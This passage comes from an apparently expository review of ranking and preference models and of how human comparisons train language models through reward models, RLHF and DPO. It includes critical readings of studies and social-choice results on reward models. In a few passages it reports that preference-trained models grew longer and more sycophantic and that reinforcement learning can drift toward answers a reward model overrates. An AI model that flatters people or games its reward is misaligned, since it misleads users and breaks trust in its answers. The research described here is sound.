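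Their comparison between models needs even more caution. In new rankings, the baseline Plackett-Luce model ordered only 48.2 percent of sushi pairs and 49.5 percent of basketball pairs correctly, slightly worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Putting each pair in the order that most people prefer can't do worse than guessing on the data used for fitting, and with thousands of sushi rankings it should do better on new ones too. The baseline was therefore probably fitted or scored badly. The results for 100 basketball teams are also puzzling, because the new model's reported pairwise accuracy is 96 percent, but its reported Kendall tau correlation of 0.56 normally corresponds to an accuracy of 78 percent.

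Some search collections also contain human judgments, in the form of relevance labels from people who graded how well each page answers the query. In 2014 Maksims Volkovs and Richard Zemel developed several aggregation methods that learn from a known target ranking and one that works without it. When the target comes from human labels, a method is scored on how closely it matches the graders' judgments, so it can score well by reproducing their mistakes.

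Music charts are even harder to classify. A Spotify chart orders songs by how often people play them, so it reflects the behaviour of millions of people, although they didn't rank the songs themselves.

### The same models on sushi, races and search lists

Seshadri and colleagues made the most direct comparison by fitting the same models to several kinds of data. They tested how well each model predicted rankings left out of the fitting. The score is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each of these rankings, so lower is better. For ten items, treating all orders as equally likely gives a score of 15.10.

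| Data | Rankings | Items | Plackett-Luce | Contextual model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 5,000 | 10 | 14.24 | 13.47 | 0.77 |
| NASCAR races, 2002 | 35 | 74 | 113.0 | 102.6 | 10.4 |
| Search lists, 727 queries | 12,838 | 3 to 50 per query | 12.2 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| Ten smaller sets of complete rankings | 5,116 | Up to 10 | 5.52 | 5.54 | −0.02 |

The contextual model, in which the items still on the list affect one another's chances, clearly did better for sushi and the races. The improvement for search lists is less certain because the standard errors of the two scores were 1.0 and 1.1. The model's extra flexibility gave no benefit on the PrefLib data in the last row.

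The improvements in score for NASCAR and sushi don't show how much more context matters in one than in the other, because each score covers a whole ranking and a model has more opportunities to gain or lose on a long one. The improvement for NASCAR is more than ten times as large. For sushi, it makes a typical new ranking about 2.2 times as probable. For NASCAR the factor is about 33,000, but it builds up over dozens of finishing places. Even if all 74 drivers had started every race, the improvement would average 0.14 per place, against 0.09 for sushi. These averages still aren't fully comparable, because predicting the next of forty drivers is different from predicting the next of five kinds of sushi. The amount of data also matters, since a flexible model has an advantage only when there is enough data to fit it well.

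So the table can't show whether human rankings depart further from Plackett-Luce than others do, but it is strong evidence that other rankings depart from it too. Races have no judge for a decoy to sway. The contextual model may do better on them because tracks differ. If a driver who is good on winding courses finishes near the front, the race was probably on a winding course, and other drivers who are good on such courses become more likely to come next. The party slates in the Irish elections may have produced a similar pattern.

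Some of the NASCAR improvement might be due to how the models were fitted. The most flexible version has 16 numbers for each driver, 1,184 in all, estimated from only 28 races in each round of testing, so it is surprising that it predicts new races well. Plackett-Luce scores are also unstable for drivers who ran few races or always finished last, so the baseline may have done worse than necessary.

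The study does not show how the Mallows model compares with other models. The Mallows model scored 22.23 on sushi, much worse than the 15.10 for treating all orders as equally likely. A Mallows model can always match that score by setting φ to 1, so the approximate fitting method must have failed. Plackett-Luce made a typical new sushi ranking about 2.4 times as probable as guessing would. This is another reason to distrust the baseline that ordered sushi pairs worse than chance.

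Other researchers compare rankings without fitting a noise model. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, draw maps on which similar sets of rankings lie close together, even if they differ in length or have unranked items at the bottom. One of their measures of similarity uses three properties:

- *Agreement* is the average size of the majority's margin over all pairs, with an adjustment for pairs that many voters leave unranked.
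- *Polarization* is how much closer the voters are to the nearest representative ranking when there are two representatives instead of one.
- *Diversity* is how far the voters remain from the nearest representative, averaged over using one to five of them.

The five-judge example scores 0.47 for agreement, 0.53 for polarization and 0.11 for diversity. It is fairly polarized because every judge gave one of two rankings, A B C or B C A.

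On a map that places PrefLib datasets by overall similarity, only the sports data clearly stood apart, while political votes and survey answers overlapped. This gives some support to separating human judgments from sports results, but it doesn't show that human psychology causes the difference. Sports data also differ in size and in which results are missing, and the map can't separate these influences.

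In other respects the sources look alike. Boehmer and Schaar found that most of their data sets had a Condorcet winner and that different voting rules often chose the same winner, as in earlier studies of elections. But about half of their data sets follow the same items over time, and each week's ranking usually resembles the previous week's, so some of the agreement comes from how they constructed the data sets.

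### Cycles in games

A consistent judge has no reason to produce cycles, but in games they can arise without anyone being inconsistent. A tennis player with a strong serve and weak ground strokes might regularly beat one opponent and lose to another who is no better overall.

In 2016 Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed a model that allows for this. In its simplest form, every player has two numbers, one for attack (the "blade") and one for exposure to attack (the "chest"). The log-odds that player i beats player j are

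attack(i) × exposure(j) − attack(j) × exposure(i)

If everyone's exposure is 1, the formula reduces to the difference between two attack scores, which is the Bradley-Terry model. When exposures differ, the formula can produce a cycle.

| Player | Attack | Exposure | Beats | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | Q | 1 | 73% |
| Q | 0 | 1 | R | 1 | 73% |
| R | −1 | −1 | P | 1 | 73% |

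The full model can give each player several such pairs of numbers, along with an ordinary strength score. Chen and Joachims tested it on online games, sports, peer grading and elections. They found substantial departures from transitivity in several of these, most clearly in the online games, where the data are contest results rather than human preferences.

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, report a similar contrast between two kinds of competition, using a more general model that is easier to fit. For StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players choose among many kinds of combat unit, the model correctly predicted 76.6 percent of held-out games, compared with 71.3 percent for Bradley-Terry. For men's professional tennis, it predicted 65.2 percent correctly, compared with 65.8 percent for Bradley-Terry.

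Lee and Chen suggest that professional tennis players have to be good at everything, because opponents quickly exploit a weakness, while StarCraft players can choose units that counter their opponent's units. They expect more cycles in lower-level tennis, but they haven't tested this.

They also report that, according to the fitted model, about 70 percent of all sets of three StarCraft players violate stochastic transitivity. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because their definition is close to the strong form and a set can violate it without containing a cycle. If the probabilities for different pairs were unrelated, 75 percent of sets would violate it. Only 1.9 percent of pairs in the training data had ever met, so nearly all the probabilities behind the figure are extrapolations.

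The better predictions are more convincing evidence of cycles, but they aren't proof either. The StarCraft data cover 2010 to 2016 and the model ignores time, so players who improved or declined could make the results look inconsistent with any single order. Changing preferences can have the same effect on one person's answers.

### Language models as judges

Language models are a newer kind of judge. They compute orderings, as search engines do, but they learn from text that people wrote, and their answers to the same question can vary. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied seven models with downloadable weights and 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks. Two tasks had true orders, with American cities ranked by population and isotopes by half-life. The other two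 asked which joke was funnier and which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma.

The researchers asked about each pair many times, in both presentation orders and with four wordings. They measured how far the answers departed from strong stochastic transitivity and compared the departures with those in answers simulated from a single ranking with noise. The departures were larger than noise could explain in nearly every case. They remained significant when the researchers analysed each wording and presentation order separately.

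There were some real cycles. The model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. But this is only one of the 19,600 sets of three possible with 50 items, and the main test doesn't count cycles.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single order, however noisy, can explain the answers, but this goes too far because their simulations assume equal noise for every item. They also state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but the normal random utility model can violate it.

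Their own results include a likely example. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to place Denver, the nineteenth largest city in the United States, third in about 41 percent of its comparisons and forty-first in most of the rest. Sets of three that included Denver violated strong transitivity 13.8 percent of the time, compared with an average of 5.7 percent. A single order with a very wide spread for Denver, like the one for sea urchin, might explain this just as well.

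They favor the explanation that each language model mixes several orders, perhaps because it learned from many people with different values. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, in which each answer either comes from one of up to five orders or is a pure guess. When they held out all the answers to some pairs, the mixture usually predicted those answers at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry order. They didn't compare the mixture with a single order that has unequal noise, and they acknowledge that correlated noise could look like a mixture.

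When the same mixture was fitted to people's answers about the runaway car, about 59 percent of their comparisons matched an order that protected children and pregnant women, 26 percent matched one that protected people of high status, such as doctors and executives, and 15 percent matched a third order. These unequal shares are equivalent to about 2.6 equally common orders. The figure for the language models ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. On this measure, one model's answers can be more divided than a crowd's. However, the highest figures are doubtful because they are close to the limit of five, and the method was less reliable in simulations with five orders.

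An analyst can measure how much a language model's answers vary by asking it the same question repeatedly, because the model can start afresh each time, whereas a person may remember their first answer. But a hundred answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred judges, because the model may repeat the same mistake every time.

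## How people's comparisons are used to train language models

Most later work on training language models with human comparisons follows a procedure that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI developed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 hired annotators supplied the human feedback.

1. Annotators write good answers to prompts, and a language model learns to imitate them. There were about 13,000 of these prompts.
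2. The model produces between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and an annotator ranks the answers from best to worst.
3. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and fit a reward model to the pairs.
4. The language model answers another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

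People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85 percent of the time.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is a neural network that calculates a score from the text of a prompt and an answer. Giving each answer its own separate score, as the Bradley-Terry model does for each team in a sports league, wouldn't help because almost every answer the language model produces during training is new.

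The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer. The *loss* on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice, and training reduces the average loss. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 2 and the rejected one 1. The gap is 1, so the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

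| Preferred score minus rejected score | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

Pairs that the model gets badly wrong have the most influence on training. Each pair's influence is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gives to the person's choice, which is 0.27 when the gap is 1 and 0.73 when the gap is −1.

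Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the data can't be used to compare answers to different prompts. Ouyang and colleagues fix the overall level of the scores by shifting them all so that the answers written by annotators average zero. Another option is to ask people to compare answers to different prompts. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), annotators agreed with each other almost as often on these comparisons (68 percent) as on comparisons of answers to the same prompt (69.5 percent).

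### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Ranking saves work because someone who ranks nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons after reading only nine texts. But these 36 comparisons contain much less information than 36 separate ones would. For example, if the annotator misreads the best answer and puts it last, that one mistake makes eight comparisons wrong.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one large data set, each answer to a nine-answer prompt appeared in eight separate training steps, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together and averaging their losses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that averaging also stops prompts with many answers from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four.

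Averaging still doesn't turn the pairs into a proper model of the ranking. If three answers are equally good, each of the six possible rankings should have probability 1/6, but multiplying the Bradley-Terry probabilities of 1/2 for the three pairs gives 1/8. The six rankings then total only 3/4, and the other 1/4 goes to the two cycles, which can't occur in a ranking. The Plackett-Luce model would give the correct 1/6, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) mentions training methods that use whole rankings in this way.

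A ranking can't contain a cycle, so a researcher who tests its pairs for transitivity will find no violations, even if the annotator's preferences were cyclic.

### Training without a separate reward model

Reinforcement learning can lead a language model towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from their starting values. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best possible language model satisfies

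new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(score / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. For example, suppose two answers start out equally likely and have scores of 2 and 1. With β = 1, the first should become about 2.7 times as likely as the second.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same equation in reverse. Raheja and Pochhi give the derivation. Solving for the score gives

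score = β × log(new probability / old probability) + β × log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. The difference between the two scores then depends only on how much training has changed the answers' probabilities. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for training the language model directly on the annotators' pairs, without a reward model or new answers to score.

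Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which reduces the loss only from 0.69 to 0.63. For a gap of 1, the ratio between the two probabilities has to change by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes can produce that factor because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model writes in. In an answer of 200 tokens, making each token about 5 percent more likely is enough.

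DPO relies on the same assumptions about people as a Bradley-Terry reward model, and it shares the problem of items that never lose. If a pair is compared only once, nothing in the data limits how wide the gap between its two answers can grow. Raheja and Pochhi describe DPO as prone to overfitting for this kind of reason, and discuss a variant that aims for a fixed gap. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning does better than DPO when the comparisons aren't diverse, because it can try out new answers, while DPO learns only from those in the data set.

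### Human comparisons and their substitutes

Language models are now trained on other signals as well as human comparisons. For some tasks, a program can check the result by running code or comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. For others, a language model can do the comparing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that human preference data may become less important as developers rely more on such methods. But they argue that these data are still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, and that people still have to decide what counts as acceptable or helpful. They give no figures for how much training depends on human comparisons, so it is hard to say how far the balance has shifted. The basic method is not obsolete, since Zeng and colleagues still present a reward model fitted to human preferences as part of the standard procedure.

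Cost is one reason to use AI judges. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) paid about $600 for 46,500 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo, or just over a cent each. They used their 6,000 human judgments only for analysis, because collecting enough for training would have cost too much.

AI judges can look almost as good as people when the test is how often they agree with a person. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, people agreed with each other 67.5 percent of the time and with an AI judge 66.5 percent of the time. A harder test is to predict what one particular person will prefer. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people talk to four language models at once and rank the conversations. They then gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a profile of each person and asked it to rank the same conversations as that person would. It picked the person's favourite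 40 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent. Pooled over everyone, however, its rankings gave the four models nearly the same scores as the human rankings did, with the top two swapped.

### How often annotators agree

The earliest agreement figures, now mainly of historical interest, come from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). When OpenAI researchers picked the best of four short texts, they agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They agreed with their hired annotators 38 percent of the time on one task and 46 percent on another.

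*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that agreement between researchers varied with the pair of summaries they compared. They agreed about 65 percent of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80 percent when one was written by a person and the other by a weaker model. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95 percent. Some of the original disagreement must therefore have come from one person noticing something another had missed, though people may also have given way to their colleagues.

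Later projects cover a wider range of tasks. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) and *HREF* (2024) compare answers to general instructions, while *RMB* (2024) separates helpfulness from harmlessness.

| Work | Agreement between people |
|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 73% (training annotators), 77% (a separate group) |
| *How Far Can Camels Go?*, 2023 | 72% |
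| Bansal and colleagues, 2023 | 63% |
| *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, 2024 | 67.5% |
| *HREF*, 2024 | 67% (60% to 74% by type of task) |
| *RMB*, 2024 | 70% (helpfulness), 86% (harmlessness) |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The 2020 figure leaves out pairs on which someone expressed indifference, while two of the 2023 studies give half a point when only one person calls a tie. Bansal and colleagues also compare each annotator with the majority of three others instead of one other person. Even so, there is no sign that agreement among annotators has increased over the years.

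People seem to agree more when the criteria are clear. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared items along four set dimensions and chose from four labels. All three gave the same label to 70 of the 100 items. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, annotators agreed 84 percent of the time on whether a single answer was acceptable, but only 72 percent on which of two answers was better.

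Agreement also limits how accurate a reward model can be. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by annotators who had supplied their training data, and 69.6 percent of those made by other annotators. Both figures are close to the 72.6 percent rate at which annotators agreed with each other, but higher accuracy may be possible. If every pair were equally hard, 72.6 percent agreement would mean that each annotator sided with the majority view about 84 percent of the time, and a model that always predicted the majority view would be right equally often. If instead everyone agreed on about 45 percent of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, no model could do better than 72.6 percent. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

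### Whether annotators agree with themselves

Differing tastes can explain why two people disagree, but they less easily explain why one person would score the same answer differently on two occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in PRISM, a data set that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected from 1,500 people and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Each person wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four language models, and scored every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show people the number.

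Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4 percent of the pairs with similar prompts. The figure is high, but it depends on what counts as a conflict and which pairs are included.

They count two scores at least 15 points apart as conflicting. The average difference over all the pairs they considered was 23.7 points, so an ordinary difference counts as a conflict. When they instead required a difference of two standard deviations, calculated separately for each annotator, the share of conflicting pairs in a broader sample fell from 54 to 21 percent.

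A more serious problem is that the method pairs ratings by prompt, although the annotators were scoring answers. Anyone who receives a good and a bad answer to the same question should score them differently, and PRISM was designed to collect such differences. Of 136 conflicting pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues examined further, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. The share of conflicts also stays between 54 and 55 percent as prompts go from loosely related to identical, as one would expect if most of the differences came from the answers.

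The paper's totals are also puzzling. For the same similarity threshold, its main table lists 136 conflicts among 683 pairs (20 percent), while an appendix lists 24,138 among 43,933 (55 percent). The headline figure for the median annotator is close to the appendix's 55 percent, so it is not good evidence that people contradict themselves more than half the time.

Better evidence comes from 44 cases where the same person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35 points. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that people often have no real preference about such content. Another possibility is that the other answers on the screen were better on one occasion than on another, which would be a context effect. Ghafouri and colleagues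 report only the repeated judgments that conflicted, so the 44 cases don't show how often people are inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Leaving out the less consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. People counted as consistent if their ratings varied little within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of their own ratings. By this measure, someone who gives every prompt on a theme the maximum rating is perfectly consistent, and separating mild cases from severe ones makes a person less consistent. This may be why the more consistent people rated harm 13 points higher on average.

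### Ratings and rankings of the same answers

Annotators can also score answers one at a time, as they did for PRISM, and researchers can derive pairwise comparisons from the scores. Scores show how much better one answer is, which a ranking can't. But people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments about aesthetics, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave the lowest or highest possible score 10 percent of the time, and another did so 81 percent of the time. The experts agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs.

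The 2026 experiment by Kirk and colleagues gives the cleanest comparison of the two methods, because each person both ranked and rated the same four conversations in one sitting. The Kendall tau correlation between a person's ranking and the order of their ratings averaged 0.57. If there are no ties, this means the two orders agreed on about 4.7 of the six pairs on average. The favourite was the same 69 percent of the time, so changing the form of the question changed the first choice in almost a third of cases, even though the same person answered both and had little time to change their mind.

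Bansal and colleagues found much less agreement, with ratings and direct comparisons conflicting on 58 percent of 500 pairs. Much of this conflict may come from ties on a coarse scale rather than from people reversing their preferences. They used a seven-point scale and treated "equal" as a third outcome, so giving two answers a 6 and then preferring one counts as a disagreement. Ties were probably common, since about 80 percent of the scores were above 4. By comparison, choosing at random among the three outcomes would produce 67 percent disagreement.

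People seemed to value different qualities when rating answers than when comparing them. They gave higher ratings to answers packed with information but preferred the more accurate answer in direct comparisons. The evaluation method also affected how well trained systems appeared to perform. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of several answers. When people judged the results by direct comparison, the system using the comparison-trained model improved on the original language model by 11.2 percentage points and the one using the ratings-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively.

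### Length, position and wording

Random mistakes partly cancel out in a large data set, but a reward model can learn any bias that most annotators share. Length is the best-known example. In the 2026 experiment by Kirk and colleagues, each additional 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied the odds that people would choose it by 1.57. People would therefore choose an answer 61 percent of the time over an otherwise equally attractive one that was 100 characters shorter. Choosing the longer answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because it may contain more useful information, and the experiment didn't vary length independently of content.

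Training made the answers longer. Two of the four models in the experiment had been trained on PRISM with forms of DPO. Their opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model, even though the models that wrote PRISM's answers had been told to use no more than 50 words. Adjusting for length removed a large part of one trained model's advantage over the original. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found no noticeable difference in length between preferred and rejected answers. The answers in their study came from a single model with a low length limit, so there may have been too little variation to reveal a bias.

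Flattery had a similar effect. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to grade each conversation's sycophancy on a ten-point scale. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point raised people's ratings by 2.25 points out of 100. The models trained on PRISM scored half a point higher for sycophancy than the others.

Position on the screen influenced people only slightly. They ranked the conversation in the last of four positions first 28.6 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected if position had no effect. Position influenced GPT-4o far more. When it ranked the human conversations, it put the first one on top 34 percent of the time and the last one on top 15 percent. Kirk and colleagues showed the conversations in random order, so neither bias could favour any one model.

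The evidence on wording comes mostly from ratings of prompts, not comparisons of answers. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent. A person's harm ratings for the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and a reworded version at 0. The group's average also differed, at 80 for the first version and 65 for the second, so the gap wasn't just random error. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a real difference. A follow-up survey tested two pairs of prompts on 15 people and found a statistically significant effect for only one pair.

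## What a single score learns when annotators disagree

A standard reward model gives each answer one score. When annotators disagree, the method used to fit the scores determines whose preferences prevail, so it works as a voting rule even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

Suppose the five judges from the voting example are annotators, and A, B and C are three answers to the same prompt. Three annotators rank them A B C and two rank them B C A. If each annotator compares every pair, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores are ordered by number of wins, so B comes first, as it does in the Borda count.

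| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Fitted Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |

Most of the annotators prefer A to B, but the reward model gives B the higher score. More comparisons from the same people wouldn't change this.

### Which pairs people compare

The scores follow total wins only if annotators compare every pair equally often. Otherwise the same five people can produce a different order.

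| Comparisons collected | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| Every pair equally often | B, A, C |
| A with B three times as often as the other pairs | A, B, C |
| B never compared with C | A first, B and C tied |
| A never compared with B | B, A, C |

In the third row, B and C tie because each loses to A by the same margin, even though all five people prefer B to C.

Near-copies of an answer can also change the order. If every annotator also ranks a slightly worse copy of A directly below A, then A has 11 wins and B has 9, so A moves into first place. This could easily happen, since a language model often gives almost the same answer twice. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work from 2025 showing that suitably reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can protect the result against these copies.

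### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the link to Borda for a much wider range of cases. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally likely to be compared. It also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score, and that a small penalty on large scores keeps the best fit finite. Under these conditions, one answer scores higher than another exactly when it has the higher average probability of beating the other answers. This average is the answer's Borda count, up to a change of scale.

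The Borda order can differ from the order of average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of benefit when an answer mentions the grant, and the other 20 percent gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, but users prefer the answer without it in 80 percent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give that answer the higher score.

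The Borda count replaces the benefit a person gets from an answer with the share of other answers that the person ranks below it, so someone who desperately needs an answer has no more influence than someone who mildly prefers it. *The Sign Estimator* similarly argues that the standard fit gives too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones, and proposes a simple replacement. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. They also prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit using comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

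Annotators can also exploit the Borda count. If the three people who prefer A claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, then A would have six wins, C five and B four, so their favourite would win.

### Scores calculated from features

A real reward model can't give each answer an arbitrary score, because it calculates scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They test the fitted ranking against two conditions:

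- *Pareto optimality*: if every annotator prefers one answer to another, it ranks higher.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority preferences form a ranking, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, it is the result.

When scores are unrestricted and every pair is equally common, the Bradley-Terry model satisfies the first condition but can violate the second, as the example of the five annotators shows. Ge and colleagues prove that when scores are computed from features, the model can violate both. Models fitted with any of a broad class of convex losses can also violate both.

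The example below adapts their proof, using two features, detail and clarity. For 60 percent of annotators, an answer's value is its detail plus four times its clarity. The other 40 percent simply dislike detail.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.5 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
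| Near-copy of F | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

The data also include near-copies of D and E with slightly less detail. Every annotator prefers the copy of F to F, but the fitted scores put F higher. The two answers are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, so the larger differences, about which people disagree, determine the weights.

One such mistake does little harm, because the two answers are nearly identical. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical, and real reward models usually learn their features instead of being given them. Still, the theorem shows that a reward model can rank two answers differently from the annotators even when the annotators are unanimous.

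They also propose a rule that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that some set of weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that beats the most rivals. This requires knowing the majority preference on every pair, but annotators usually compare only a few pairs. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that works with partial preferences and violates the two conditions less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model, on both synthetic and real data. Making it efficient for large numbers of answers is still an open problem.

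### How much average benefit a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far a method can fall short of the best average benefit. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in value multiplied by a number β. If β is 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the first 99 percent of the time. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average value to the average value the method achieves.

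Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5, and 20 percent of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80 percent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. People then choose A over any other answer almost exactly half the time, although A's average value is 0.20 and each other answer's is only 0.08. If each person makes one comparison, the data don't distinguish A from the rest. When there are many answers, any method will therefore probably choose one of the others, even though A's average value is 2.5 times as high.

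For β = 5, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 from one comparison per person. A Bradley-Terry reward model guarantees a distortion of at most 6.4 if training can move the language model any distance from its starting point towards high scores. But developers normally limit that distance, and the reward model's worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β.

This happens because the relative scores of two answers that the language model does give can depend on comparisons with a third that it hardly ever gives. Suppose the model almost never produces C, and the limit on training keeps it that way. The practical choice is between A and B, but if most comparisons involve C, the scores of A and B depend mainly on how each does against C. In the proof, this is why an answer that only a tiny minority likes gets a higher score than a much more valuable one. If the choice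 of one answer for a pair also depends on the other, the distortion has no upper limit.

These are worst cases, and the exponential result relies on comparisons of answers very unlike those the language model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad the distortion can be when the compared answers match the model's usual ones. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, annotators ranked answers from the language model itself, so the mismatch was probably much smaller, at least at the start of training.

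### What anonymous comparisons reveal about groups

If people fall into groups with different tastes, an obvious solution is to find the groups and fit separate scores for each. Whether this is possible depends on what the annotators were asked.

Suppose half the annotators give answers A, B and C scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them the opposite scores. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if nobody had a preference. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use an example of this kind to prove that one comparison per anonymous person can't, in general, reveal the distribution of preferences. But if each person chooses the best of all three, A and C each get 44 percent of the choices and B gets only 12 percent, whereas indifferent people would choose each answer a third of the time.

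The general result comes from economics. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices from several options can reveal the whole distribution of preferences. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it for annotators, the theorem has these conditions:

- Each person chooses from at least three answers, with the probabilities that the Plackett-Luce model gives for a first pick.
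- Each person's scores are weighted sums of known features, and only the weights differ between people.
- The features vary freely, at least within a small range around zero.
- The answers people see don't depend on their preferences.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the averages of the weights' powers to determine their distribution.

Expanding the choice formula shows why two options aren't enough. If g is the gap between two answers' scores for one person, that person chooses the first answer with probability

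1/2 + g/4 − g³/48 + …

when g is small. Averaging over people gives the averages of g, g³ and the other odd powers. The average of g², which is needed to measure how much people differ, never appears. The formula for choosing among three answers includes the even powers as well.

The theorem assumes a particular form of noise, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that one ranking per person can't separate taste from error. A population with fixed tastes and no noise could make exactly the same choices among A, B and C.

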